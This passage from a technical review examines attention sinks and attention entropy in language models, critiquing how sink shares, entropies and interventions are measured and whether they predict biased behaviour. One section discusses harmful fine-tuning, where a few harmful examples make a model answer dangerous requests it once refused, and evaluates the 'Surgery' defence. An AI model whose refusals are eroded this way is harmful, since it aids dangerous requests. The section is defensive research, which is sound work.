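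Llama gained the most although its attention to BOS barely changed, so the size of the change in attention does not predict the benefit. A token with the same attention weight can contribute something different if its value vector changes. The intervention changes both the content of BOS and the attention to other tokens, and Zhu and colleagues did not separate the two effects, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the change in BOS's value vector.

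The lower attention to BOS may not depend on the summary's content. Peng and colleagues traced the sink to the first position's attention output, which is unusual because it involves no averaging. Letting BOS attend to the prompt in an early layer makes its output an average like any other, which could weaken the sink regardless of what information BOS receives. One could test this by giving BOS the summary of a different prompt. If attention to BOS still fell but accuracy did not improve, the summary's content would explain the original accuracy gain.

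Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, tried a similar change in models that also process audio. They opened the mask for sink tokens from the layer where sinks first appear to the second-to-last layer. The heads' outputs at the sink remained nearly identical, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.25 points. The choice of starting layer could explain why BOS changed so much more in Zhu and colleagues' models. Once a sink has a massive activation, adding a vector of ordinary length hardly changes its direction. If the sink's vector is 1,000 times as long as the added one, the shift is at most a tenth of a percent.

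Yoo and colleagues also found that the sink's value vector is short but has a distinct structure, with some coordinates much larger than others. When they rotated other tokens' head outputs towards this vector, accuracy on three parts of a benchmark rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. These gains are small, but they fit the view that a sink adds a constant bias whose direction matters. Such a sink would affect the model without containing anything specific to the text.

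### Naming a head from its pattern

Knowing which token a head attends to in one kind of text may also be of little help in predicting what the head does elsewhere. Earlier research had identified an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that measures the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours in the same head on ordinary text. Claude splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. The head also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

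The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, which suggests that the head distinguishes them. They also accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, but they did not reveal the exact rule. When the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, they found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, but they don't explain the cutoff.

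Another head's earlier name was too narrow. Researchers knew it as the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, including a speaker's name in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this is one general behaviour, though they haven't surveyed the head systematically.

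These cases limit what we can conclude from a head being active on one kind of text and dormant on another. Removing the Llama head that Guo and colleagues studied made predictions of code worse, which is good evidence that the head helps with code. But it may do something else on text they didn't test, or respond to something that code shares with tables and lists. Similarly, a head that shifts attention away from its sink when a post names a social group might respond to any plural noun.

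Sinks also complicate the analysis of individual token pairs. A head can score relevant words higher than the sink, so that it attends to a relevant word if there is one and to the sink otherwise. The score of a single pair doesn't reveal this rule, because softmax makes each attention weight depend on the other tokens' scores. Luger and colleagues note that their analysis, which examines one pair at a time, would miss such behaviour.

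### What weights, norms and interventions can support

Taken alone, an attention weight tells us how a head divided its attention on a given input. It is enough to establish that a sink exists or that a head treats code differently from encyclopedia articles. It can also suggest which heads to study further, but it doesn't measure a head's importance. Yoo and colleagues removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni and measured performance on a test of whether the model invents sights or sounds:

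| Layer and head | Attention to the sink | Change in performance after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.755 | +1.36% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.663 | +1.14% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.776 | −3.91% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.877 | −2.68% |

Heads with almost the same sink share had opposite effects. Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the sink's value vector does more than absorb attention. But a head that gives the sink 0.776 of its attention still gives 0.224 to other tokens, whose value vectors are much longer. The useful part of the output could come entirely from those tokens.

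Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did, gives a better guide to how much each token adds than the weight alone. It distinguishes a sink that supplies almost nothing from one that supplies a large constant bias. This distinction may matter in practice. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that detects hallucinations using only attention to sinks, and it relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors.

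However, norms don't solve the problem that different weights can produce the same output. In the example with three words, the sink's norm is correctly zero, but word 3 still appears to contribute least with weights A and most with weights B. Long vectors can also cancel each other, and later layers may not use a vector's direction. A norm measures how much a token adds to one head's output, which can differ from how much it changes the model's prediction.

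Showing that a token affects the prediction requires an intervention, and the result depends on what one changes. In the example with weights A, deleting the sink and rescaling the remaining weights increases the output from (0.30, 0.30) to about (0.55, 0.55), even though the sink contributed nothing. Setting the sink's value vector to zero would change nothing because it is already zero. Deletion tests whether the head depends on having a token that absorbs attention weight, while changing the value vector tests whether the sink adds anything to the output.

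Yoo and colleagues' test of the sink's key has the same ambiguity as deletion. They set the key's largest coordinate to zero, which moved much of the attention to other tokens, and accuracy on one video benchmark fell from 65.79% to 61.31%. They conclude that the key carries meaningful information. The drop shows that the model relies on the sink's high scores, but the extra weight on other tokens could have caused it even if the key carries no information.

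The most informative test for an over-learned word would change the value vectors while holding the attention weights fixed. One could run a hate-speech detector on a post that names a group and, in every head and layer, replace the value vectors at the name's position with those of a neutral word. A change in the score would show that the detector used information from that position. One would have to repeat the test with the same name in a different sentence to find out whether the information came from the name or from the surrounding words.

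## Whether the statistics can be compared across inputs, heads and models

Researchers usually compare a sink share or an entropy between texts, heads or models and look for the cause of any difference, rather than interpreting one value on its own. This comparison was safe for Guo and colleagues' study of Llama's code head because they compared one head with itself. When more than one thing changes, the difference can come from the length of the texts, the tokeniser or the order of two averaging steps, even if both models learned the same thing.

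### Longer texts

Suppose a head always gives the first token 20 times as much weight as any other token. The token at position $i$ then gives it a share of $20/(19+i)$, which falls as more tokens become visible. The sink metric averages this share over the whole text:

| Length of text | Average share in this head | Average share if attention is even |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| 64 tokens | 0.45 | 0.07 |
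| 256 tokens | 0.21 | 0.02 |

With the usual threshold of 0.3, this head has a sink at 64 tokens but not at 256, although its scores are the same. With a threshold of 0.5, it has already lost its sink at 64. Gu and colleagues found that their metric also tended to fall in real models as texts became longer, based on 100 texts, and that the fall was more obvious at stricter thresholds. They therefore advise fixing the length, for example at 64 tokens. Dividing by the even share would not solve the problem, because that ratio rises from 3.5 to 8.6 in the table.

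*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) uses the same threshold of 0.3 on texts of 16 tokens. It studies Falcon-Mamba-7B, which is not a transformer, through internal weights that play a similar role to attention. In a 16-token text, attention spread evenly over the available tokens already gives the first token 0.21 on average, so the paper's results aren't directly comparable with figures measured at 64 tokens.

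Length affects entropy too. Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so each added token takes weight from the others. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) explains that entropy must approach its maximum as a text grows if the scores stay within fixed limits. If a head scores ten relevant tokens 5 points above all the rest, those ten receive 94% of the attention in a text of 100 tokens but 13% in a text of 10,000. The entropy rises from 2.65 to 8.70 nats, and the normalised entropy from 0.57 to 0.94.

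Dividing the entropy by $\ln n$ gives even attention a value of 1 at every length, but it creates a new error for heads that attend to a fixed number of tokens. A head that attends evenly to the last ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30 nats in any longer text, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.50 at 100 tokens to 0.25 at 10,000.

Testing models on texts of the same length avoids both errors. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) did this and found that models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy at every test length. This difference between the models is real, but it may not reflect more selective attention to words. Barbero and colleagues found that training on longer texts also produces more sinks, and a larger sink share could explain the lower entropy.

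### How a tokeniser splits words

Two models can read the same sentence as different numbers of tokens. If word $w$ receives a total weight of $A_w$, and its $m_w$ pieces share that weight evenly, then

$$H_{\text{tokens}} = H_{\text{words}} + \sum_w A_w \ln m_w$$

A head that divides its attention evenly between two words has an entropy of 0.69 nats if each word is one token, and 1.39 if the tokeniser splits each word in two. Tokenisation also changes the sink share. If BOS has ten times the weight of any other token, it receives half the attention when a sentence is split into ten tokens and 40% when the same sentence is split into 15.

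This could mislead a study of bias, because tokenisers usually split rare words into more pieces. The name of a small social group could then have a different entropy from the name of a large one, even if a detector treats the two alike. Summing the weights on each word's pieces before computing the entropy removes the extra term in the formula, but it doesn't correct the sink share, because the extra pieces have already taken weight from BOS.

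### Where to set the threshold

A threshold can turn a small difference in attention into a large difference in the sink metric. If every head in one model gives the first token an average attention of 0.31 and every head in another gives it 0.29, the sink metric can be 100% for the first model and 0% for the second.

Repeating the analysis at several thresholds shows whether a result depends on the threshold chosen. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) forced one token in the middle of a text to attend only to itself, as the first token does. This made the token more of a sink in all five models tested, and the overall trend held at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5.

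*Before Attention Sinks Form* got less consistent results when it measured the layer where sinks first appear. It tried 24 combinations of the attention threshold, a second cut-off and the range of attending tokens. The median layer was always 4 for Qwen2.5 and always 7 for Qwen3, but it ranged from 5 to 8 for GLM-4 and from 6 to 11 for GLM-Z1. Whether sinks appear earlier in GLM-Z1 than in Qwen3 therefore depends on the settings.

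### Averaging before or after computing entropy

If one head puts all its attention on word A and another puts all of it on word B, both have an entropy of zero. Averaging their weights gives 0.5 for each word, and the entropy of that average is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, although neither head spreads its attention. The entropy of the averaged weights is never lower than the average of the heads' entropies, and it can be higher by as much as $\ln N$ for $N$ heads, which is 3.47 nats for a layer with 32.

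The same error occurs when researchers average over inputs, so *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, computes the entropy separately for each input. It also divides each entropy by the maximum possible value, because one of its datasets has 4 blocks of features and the other has 35.

A shared sink reduces the error from averaging heads' attention before computing entropy. Suppose two heads each put 0.8 of their attention on BOS and the other 0.2 on one word, which is different for each head. Each head's entropy is 0.50 nats, but the entropy of their averaged attention is 0.64. The gap is a fifth of $\ln 2$ because the heads differ in only a fifth of their attention. Removing a model's sinks can therefore raise the entropy of a layer's averaged attention partly by exposing existing differences between heads.

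An average over heads also hides the differences between them. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted each head's entropy separately and found that it changed markedly with the attending token in some heads but followed a different pattern in others. The average sink share is simpler to handle because averaging over heads first or tokens first gives the same result.

### Sinks that appear in the middle layers

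Comparison is also difficult because the tokens that act as sinks can change from layer to layer. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, tested models from 11 families on long solutions to maths problems. They looked for tokens whose internal vectors pointed in almost the same direction as that of BOS. Some became sinks in the same early layer as BOS and remained sinks from then on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, these included two tokens from the chat template, the fixed text that marks the turns in a conversation. Others, which they call secondary sinks, behaved like ordinary tokens until a later layer and were sinks for only 2 to 22 layers.

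| Model | Layer where BOS becomes a sink | Main layers where secondary sinks form | Secondary sinks in 30 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | None | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 | None | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4 | 22 | 75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 16 | 134 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 7 to 9 | 33,727 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 14 to 19 | 7 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 4 | 12 to 14 | 68,709 |

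Almost all the models with secondary sinks belong to the Qwen family or derive from it. DeepSeek trained versions of both Llama and Qwen on its own model's reasoning, but Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in the Llama version, so training on reasoning is not enough to produce them. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support mathematical reasoning, because they are much more common in Qwen's maths models. But Qwen2-Math-7B also encodes position with a rotary base a hundred times smaller than Qwen2-7B's, so the maths text isn't the only difference between the two models.

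In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the feed-forward network in layer 22 forms the secondary sinks. Wong and colleagues followed 75 tokens through this network and found that the tokens' vectors had little similarity to the BOS vector on entering but were nearly parallel to it on leaving. The longer the network's output vector, the more attention the token drew and the more layers its sink lasted. Earlier layers help select the tokens, since the future sinks were already distinguishable from other uninformative tokens by layer 19. Replacing the future sinks' vectors with an average token's vector in the earlier layers often prevented the sinks from forming, and later replacements worked better.

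Wong and colleagues describe the affected tokens as semantically uninformative. Many are line breaks, spaces and commas, but about a third of those in Qwen3-14B are digits, which can matter in a maths problem.

Attention to BOS falls towards the middle layers and is lowest near the layers where the secondary sinks emerge. Wong and colleagues think the secondary sinks may compensate for the weakened BOS sink, but the secondary sinks could also be taking attention from BOS. Preventing the secondary sinks from forming and then measuring attention to BOS would help distinguish these explanations.

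Measuring BOS alone misses this shift. Suppose BOS's share of attention falls from 0.80 in one layer to 0.50 in a later one, where a secondary sink takes 0.30. The sinks still take 0.80 in total, but the drop in BOS's share makes it look as if the heads have started attending to words. The entropy computed without BOS is also wrong. If the remaining 0.20 is spread evenly over 20 words, removing only BOS gives 1.87 nats, which corresponds to an even spread over 6.5 tokens. Removing both sinks gives 3.00 nats, which corresponds to an even spread over all 20 words.

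Tests on short texts can also miss secondary sinks. Wong and colleagues' examples from the 14-billion-parameter model are at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530, far beyond the end of a 64-token text.

### Four definitions of entropy in reasoning models

Li and colleagues tested how much the definition of entropy matters in Qwen models trained by reinforcement learning. The models wrote solutions to maths problems, and a program rewarded correct final answers. For each token in a solution, Li and colleagues computed the entropy of one layer's averaged attention in several ways:

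| Definition | Weights used | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | All visible tokens | The maximum grows with position |
| Normalised | All visible tokens, with the result divided by $\ln n$ | Falls with position if the number of attended tokens is fixed |
| Top-$k$ | The $k$ largest weights, rescaled to sum to one | Leaves out many small weights |
| Fixed-position | The first 256 positions, rescaled to sum to one | Leaves out later text |

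The choice of entropy definition can reverse a ranking. A token that attends evenly to 20 of 100 visible tokens has a raw entropy of 3.00 nats and a normalised entropy of 0.65. A token that attends evenly to 40 of 10,000 has a raw entropy of 3.69 nats and a normalised entropy of 0.40. The second token ranks higher on raw entropy but lower on normalised entropy, and the two tie on top-16 entropy at 2.77 nats.

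Li and colleagues used normalised entropy in their training experiments. They called the 20% of tokens with the lowest normalised entropy in each solution "anchors" and the 20% with the highest "explorers", and trained Qwen3-8B-Base on one group at a time. The table gives average scores on four maths tests and on the hardest of them, AIME.

| Tokens used in training | Average | AIME |
|---|---|---|
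| All | 34.39 | 5.83 |
| Random 20% | 33.70 | 8.12 |
| Anchors | 31.72 | 5.60 |
| Explorers, all eight runs | 22.10 | 4.62 |
| Explorers, the three runs that did not collapse | 35.80 | 12.31 |

Training on anchors was stable but produced a worse model than training on the same number of randomly selected tokens. Five of the eight explorer runs collapsed, many into very short answers. The other three performed best of all, but one can identify them only after seeing the results. Li and colleagues treat them as a sign that explorer tokens contain useful information, not as a training method.

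They then trained on all tokens but gradually shifted the emphasis from low-entropy to high-entropy tokens, which raised the average from 34.39 to 37.15. They argue that the model needs stable anchors first. But the reverse order averaged 36.85, so the order made little difference overall, although it did matter on AIME (9.75 against 3.78).

The grouping partly holds under other definitions of entropy. Under normalised, raw and top-256 entropy, low-entropy tokens needed fewer positions than high-entropy tokens to account for a given amount of attention. This is almost guaranteed, because entropy and the number of positions needed both measure how concentrated attention is. During training, the anchors' average entropy also stayed below the explorers' under the raw, top-$k$ and fixed-position definitions.

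The distance of the attended tokens is less robust. Anchors attended slightly further back than explorers when the groups were chosen by normalised entropy, but explorers attended much further back when they were chosen by raw entropy. The gap shrank when Li and colleagues looked only at the first 512 tokens of each solution, which suggests that text length caused much of it. Low entropy therefore doesn't mean local attention. These results compare group averages, so they don't show how many tokens would change groups, or whether explorers chosen by raw entropy would make training collapse.

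None of the four definitions removes the sink, so a token that gives most of its attention to the first token can count as an anchor even if it attends to no word in particular. Secondary sinks could produce more of these anchors. Wong and colleagues found 104 secondary sinks in the same Qwen3-8B-Base model, all formed in layer 16, and Li and colleagues mostly measured entropy later, in layer 20. High entropy is also ambiguous because Li and colleagues averaged attention across heads before computing it, so an explorer could be a token whose heads each focus on a different word.

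### What a comparison should report

A comparison should at least use the same texts and prompt format, and measure attention from the same positions. If the tokenisers differ, researchers should match the texts by words and report how many tokens each model received.

A claim about a training method or architecture also needs several training runs with different seeds. The three runs of one tiny model in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points in sink share. With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten points at the usual 5% significance level would require roughly 60 runs of each design. Three runs are too few to estimate the variation well, and it may be smaller in large models. But until someone has measured it, a difference between single runs of two designs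 is weak evidence.

Researchers should report the sink's share of attention and the entropy without the sink for every head, computed before any averaging over heads. They can add a summary, but the individual values let readers apply another threshold and see whether a few heads cause the difference. They should also list the tokens they counted as sinks in each layer.

Finally, some models have a built-in sink score, and their results should include the share of attention it absorbs. Suppose it absorbs 0.6 of a head's attention, BOS receives 0.1 and the words receive 0.3. The built-in sink and BOS together receive 0.7, which is the figure to compare with the sink share in a model without a built-in sink. BOS's share alone is 0.1, or 0.25 if the weights on real tokens are rescaled to sum to one.

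## Whether attention statistics predict biased behaviour

Even a well-matched comparison shows only that attention differs between two texts, heads or models. A bias matters because it affects what a model writes or decides, so the difference in attention also has to predict a difference in output. Evidence on this comes from studies of gender stereotypes, models that favour certain parts of a prompt, and models that become harmful through further training.

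### Changing the attention behind a pronoun

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, tested whether attention carries gender bias in GPT-2. One of their sentences begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model rates two ways of continuing it. "Was caring" makes sense if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. For this sentence, the bias measure is

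$$y = \frac{p(\text{was screaming})}{p(\text{was caring})}$$

If the model had no stereotypes about nurses and farmers, changing "she" to "he" would leave $y$ the same. The total effect is the average proportional change in $y$ after the swap. It was 0.25 in GPT-2 small (an average rise of 25%) and 1.05 in GPT-2 XL. It was 0.07 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random parameters, so most of the effect came from training.

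To measure attention's part in this, Vig and colleagues recorded the weights a head computes when the sentence contains "he". They then ran the sentence with "she", replacing the head's weights with the recorded ones. The resulting change in $y$ is the indirect effect through that head. An attention map can show that a head's weights differ between the two sentences, but a swap like this is needed to tell whether the difference changes the prediction.

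A few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the rest. Swapping the weights in ten well-chosen heads had as large an effect as swapping them in all 144. The other 134 may still matter, because many heads reduced the effect and could have cancelled the contributions of others. Of the three most influential heads, one attended to the stereotypical person, one to the person who goes against the stereotype, and one to the words just after the stereotypical person. A search of attention maps for weight on "nurse" could easily have missed this last head.

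Vig and colleagues did not calculate sink share or entropy, and both can miss the kind of difference they found. Suppose a head divides its attention like this:

| Pronoun | First token | "nurse" | "farmer" | Sink share | Entropy | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.898 | 0.562 |
| he | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.898 | 0.562 |

The head follows the stereotype by linking "she" to the nurse and "he" to the farmer, but all three statistics are the same for both pronouns. In heads where the sink share does change with the pronoun, researchers could test how much of the bias depends on it by splitting the swap into two versions. One version would copy only the sink share and keep the proportions among the words, and the other would copy only the proportions.

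A statistic that predicts the output may still be weak evidence about the training data. In these sentences, the size of the total effect correlated only weakly (0.17 to 0.26) with how strongly the two occupations are associated with men or women.

An association can also be stored in a word's own vector, where attention weights don't show it. With sentences such as "The nurse said that", Vig and colleagues replaced some coordinates of the vector at "nurse" with their values for "man". The effects were strongest in the input vectors and the first layer. This is partly a result of the method, because replacing the whole input vector is the same as replacing the word.

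### Scoring heads for bias

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, used gradients to estimate how much each attention head contributes to stereotypes. They found that a small group of heads contributed far more than the others, according to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026). Masking this group reduced the measured bias with little loss in overall performance. The 2026 paper looks for such heads in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2.

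Masking is a cruder intervention than swapping weights because it removes everything a head does. Earlier work had linked one of the influential heads in GPT-2 to working out whom a pronoun refers to. Without that head, a model might choose the stereotypical person less often only because it had become worse at linking pronouns to anyone. A test of overall performance could miss this loss if few of its questions depend on pronouns.

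*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) treats this kind of attribution as non-identifiable, meaning that more than one explanation fits the same measurements. A gradient score also doesn't measure how much attention a head gives the sink. To find out whether sink share or entropy identifies biased heads, researchers would have to compare each head's statistics with the effects of intervening on that head. The trials of the entropy penalty don't provide that comparison, because the penalty changes attention throughout the network.

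### Preferences for parts of a prompt

Language models often use information better in some parts of a prompt than in others. One study tested five models for this by placing the passage that answers a question at the top, middle or bottom of a list of irrelevant passages. It used 2,000 questions in each of five languages (English, Russian, German, Hindi and Vietnamese), and another language model judged the answers.

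| Model | Accuracy, top | Accuracy, middle | Accuracy, bottom | Output entropy, top | Output entropy, middle | Output entropy, bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.743 | 0.671 | 0.655 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.470 | 0.191 | 0.190 | 0.193 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.748 | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.202 | 0.209 | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.752 | 0.744 | 0.767 | 0.101 | 0.107 | 0.105 |
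| DeepSeek 7B | 0.683 | 0.697 | 0.753 | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

Llama did 9 percentage points better when the answer was at the top than at the bottom, while DeepSeek did 7 points better when it was at the bottom. Averaged over the models, accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle, but only Mistral and Qwen followed that pattern on their own. Position mattered less when the results were averaged by language, with a gap of at most 4 points.

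The entropy in the table measures uncertainty about the next word, not the spread of attention. Llama's output entropy hardly changed as its accuracy fell, so the model was about as confident in the positions where it made more errors as in the others.

The same study offers a theory connecting position to attention entropy, based on assumptions instead of measured attention weights. The theory assumes that in every layer, each token gives a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of its attention to the first token and distributes the rest according to content. Under these assumptions, if $\lambda$ is more than half, all tokens gradually become copies of the first. The tokens are then indistinguishable by content, and attention entropy approaches its maximum, $\ln n$.

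This conclusion contradicts the assumption. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 in a text of 1,000 tokens, the entropy can't exceed 3.43 nats, about half the maximum of 6.91, even if the remaining attention is spread evenly. Only the content-based part can approach the maximum. The claim that tokens become copies of the first token is also doubtful, because sinks in language models often have very short value vectors. High attention entropy doesn't reliably make the output uncertain either, given the weak negative correlation that Li and colleagues measured.

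A strong sink at the start of the prompt doesn't imply a preference for the first passage. The first token is usually a marker, and a head can give it 0.8 of its attention and still favour the last passage with the remaining 0.2. Peng and colleagues found high sink metrics in both Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B. In the multilingual comparison, Llama clearly favoured the top, but Mistral did almost equally well at either end.

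A preference for early text can arise even when no head has a sink. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study how the importance of early positions accumulates in a transformer. For example, suppose each of three tokens under a causal mask attends evenly to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token's vector is unchanged, the second is an equal mixture of the first two, and the third is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, the third token averages these three vectors, so its new vector is 11/18 the original first token, 5/18 the second and 2/18 the third.

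In this calculation, attention has the highest possible entropy at every step, but the first token ends up with more than five times the weight of the third. The calculation leaves out the vector that each token keeps from layer to layer, which would shift weight towards later tokens. Still, it shows that a positional preference can come from the way layers combine, so the entropy of any single layer may not reveal it.

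More recent models show that such preferences aren't fixed properties of transformers. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4 did almost equally well wherever the answer was. Qwen3-30B-MoE did too in English, but its accuracy varied noticeably with position in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. Architecture alone can't explain this difference, because the model's architecture is the same in every language. The amount of training text in each language might help explain it, as might the number of tokens a passage splits into.

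### Sink shares and harmful fine-tuning

*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect sinks with unwanted behaviour. When companies let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data, a few harmful examples in that data can make the model answer dangerous requests that it previously refused. The paper proposes using each head's sink share to identify which heads learn this behaviour.

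They first find the token that attracts the most attention across all heads. A head's sink value $\alpha_h$ is the average attention that this token receives from the other tokens. They then calculate

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answers}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

The "sink divergence" $d_h$ compares a head on two sets of text in the same model, one pairing harmful requests with harmful answers and the other pairing them with refusals. It does not compare the head before and after training. Liu and colleagues claim that heads with a positive $d_h$ learn harmful behaviour and that heads with a negative $d_h$ support refusals.

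About half the heads fell into each group. When Liu and colleagues used a defence called Lisa and raised the proportion of harmful training examples from zero to half, the number of positive heads grew from 553 to 580. The harmfulness scores reported with these counts match their results for Llama 3 8B, which has 1,024 heads, so the proportion of positive heads rose from 54% to 57%. Harmfulness also rose, and Liu and colleagues infer a causal connection. But adding harmful examples could have caused both changes independently. A better test would be to train many models on the same mixture and check whether those with more positive heads were also more harmful.

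They also disabled heads from each group. According to the experiment's heading, the figure caption and the later argument, disabling positive heads makes the model less harmful, but one sentence in the description reports the opposite. That sentence is probably a slip, but it matters because the idle-head view predicts the result it reports. A positive head gives the sink more attention on harmful answers than on refusals, so on this view it should be less active on harmful answers, and disabling it should mainly weaken refusals.

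The length of the texts could also affect the sign of $d_h$. The head in the earlier example always gives the first token 20 times as much weight as any other. Its sink value, excluding the first token's attention to itself, is 0.45 on a 64-token text and 0.20 on a 256-token text. If refusals were 64 tokens long and harmful answers 256, $d_h$ would be about −0.24, even though the head doesn't respond to harm. The main text reports no control for length.

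### The defence built on sink divergence

Surgery adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss $f$:

$$\mathcal{L} = f + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal{H}} \max(0, d_h)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of all heads, and $\lambda$, usually 300, sets the penalty's strength. At each training step, the company calculates $d_h$ from its own batches of harmful answers and refusals, then pushes every positive value towards zero or below.

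Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest school maths problems. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to new malicious requests that a moderation classifier judged unsafe. Two of the six competitors in the table, the defences Lisa and SafeGrad, try to keep the model close to its original, safer state. On each model, at least one of these two had the lowest harmful score of the six.

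| Method | Llama 3 8B, harmful score | Llama 3 8B, maths accuracy | Gemma 2 9B, harmful score | Gemma 2 9B, maths accuracy | Qwen2.5 14B, harmful score | Qwen2.5 14B, maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 27.6 | 64.7 | 27.3 | 77.0 | 27.3 | 90.7 |
| Lisa | 14.8 | 69.5 | 32.2 | 74.9 | 17.2 | 86.4 |
| SafeGrad | 18.5 | 65.3 | 9.5 | 80.4 | 17.3 | 90.5 |
| Surgery | 8.9 | 68.5 | 8.2 | 77.1 | 11.3 | 89.7 |

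Surgery had the lowest harmful score on all three models, though on Gemma it beat SafeGrad by only 1.3 points and lost 3.3 points in maths accuracy. The advantage also held on requests from other collections, which is useful evidence because the harmful training examples and the main test both come from BeaverTails. On HarmBench, for example, the Llama model's harmful score was 9.5 with Surgery and 20.75 with Lisa, the best competitor.

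These results show that the defence works in the reported tests, but not that sink divergence identifies the heads that learn harmful behaviour. Surgery lowered the harmful score from 15.1 to 5.5 even when the fine-tuning data contained no harmful examples, a drop of 9.6 points, or about half the drop when a tenth of the data was harmful. Because the model had no harmful examples to learn from, the 9.6-point drop must have another cause. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and Surgery may prevent this.

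The penalty also gives the model extra information by requiring it, at every step, to process harmful answers and refusals differently. A penalty on some other internal difference between the two might help just as much. Liu and colleagues found that over 96% of heads moved towards the negative group, but the penalty directly rewards that change, so the change doesn't explain why the model became safer.

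As the penalty strength $\lambda$ rose from 0.1 to 500, the Llama model's harmful score fell steadily from 25.0 to 8.4. In Qwen, however, raising $\lambda$ from 300 to 500 nearly doubled the score, from 11.3 to 22.2. It would be useful to measure sink divergence in the Qwen model with $\lambda = 500$. If nearly all its heads still had a negative $d_h$, a negative $d_h$ would not be enough to make a model safe.

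The main text reports no control that uses the same data and penalty strength but reverses the sign of $d_h$, either in all heads or in a random half of them. If these versions worked as well as the original, the defence would depend little on the direction of the divergence. If only the original worked, the claim about direction would be much stronger, though researchers would still have to show that the statistic can predict harmful behaviour in a model trained without the penalty.

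### A test with a planted association

To test properly whether attention statistics predict biased behaviour, researchers need to know how strong a bias is before they look at attention. D'Angelo and colleagues knew the prior in their Markov chains, but they trained with the independent prior at only one strength. The following proposal would vary the strength of a social association in a hate-speech detector.

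A controlled test can use posts in which the name of a group can be replaced without changing anything else. It needs three invented names that the tokeniser splits into the same number of tokens, each used equally often. The first name carries the planted association, and 50%, 60%, 75% or 90% of the posts containing it are abusive, depending on the version of the data. For the second name, the corresponding figures are 50%, 40%, 25% and 10%, which keeps the overall number of abusive posts constant. The third name is neutral, with 50% of its posts abusive in every version. Only the pairing of names and posts changes between versions.

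If half of all posts are abusive and a proportion $\theta$ of those with the first name are, the strength of the association is

$$\beta = \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

The four proportions give strengths of 0, 0.41, 1.10 and 2.20. Ten training runs at each strength would give 40 detectors. All 40 should start from the same pretrained BERT, so that a given head has roughly the same role in each.

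The researchers would then run the detectors on new posts and measure attention from the planted name and from the neutral name in otherwise identical sentences. For each of BERT's 144 heads, they would record the difference between the two names in sink share and in entropy without the sink. They would use these differences to predict $\beta$ before seeing any of the detectors' decisions. With 288 numbers for each detector and only 40 detectors, a statistical model could easily fit noise. The researchers should therefore test its predictions on strengths left out of the fitting, and repeat the analysis with shuffled strengths to measure how accurate the predictions could be by chance.

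The next step is to measure the association each detector has learned, which is the change in its log-odds of "abusive" when the planted name replaces the neutral one in the same post. This may differ from $\beta$, because a detector can ignore or exaggerate an association in its data. A useful attention statistic should predict the learned association, particularly among detectors trained at the same $\beta$.

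Two interventions would then show whether attention causes the behaviour. The first, which Vig and colleagues used, keeps the planted name in the post but uses the attention weights computed for the neutral name. The second keeps the original attention weights but replaces the value vectors at the name's position. If only the second removes the bias, sink share and entropy might still predict the bias, but as side effects of training.

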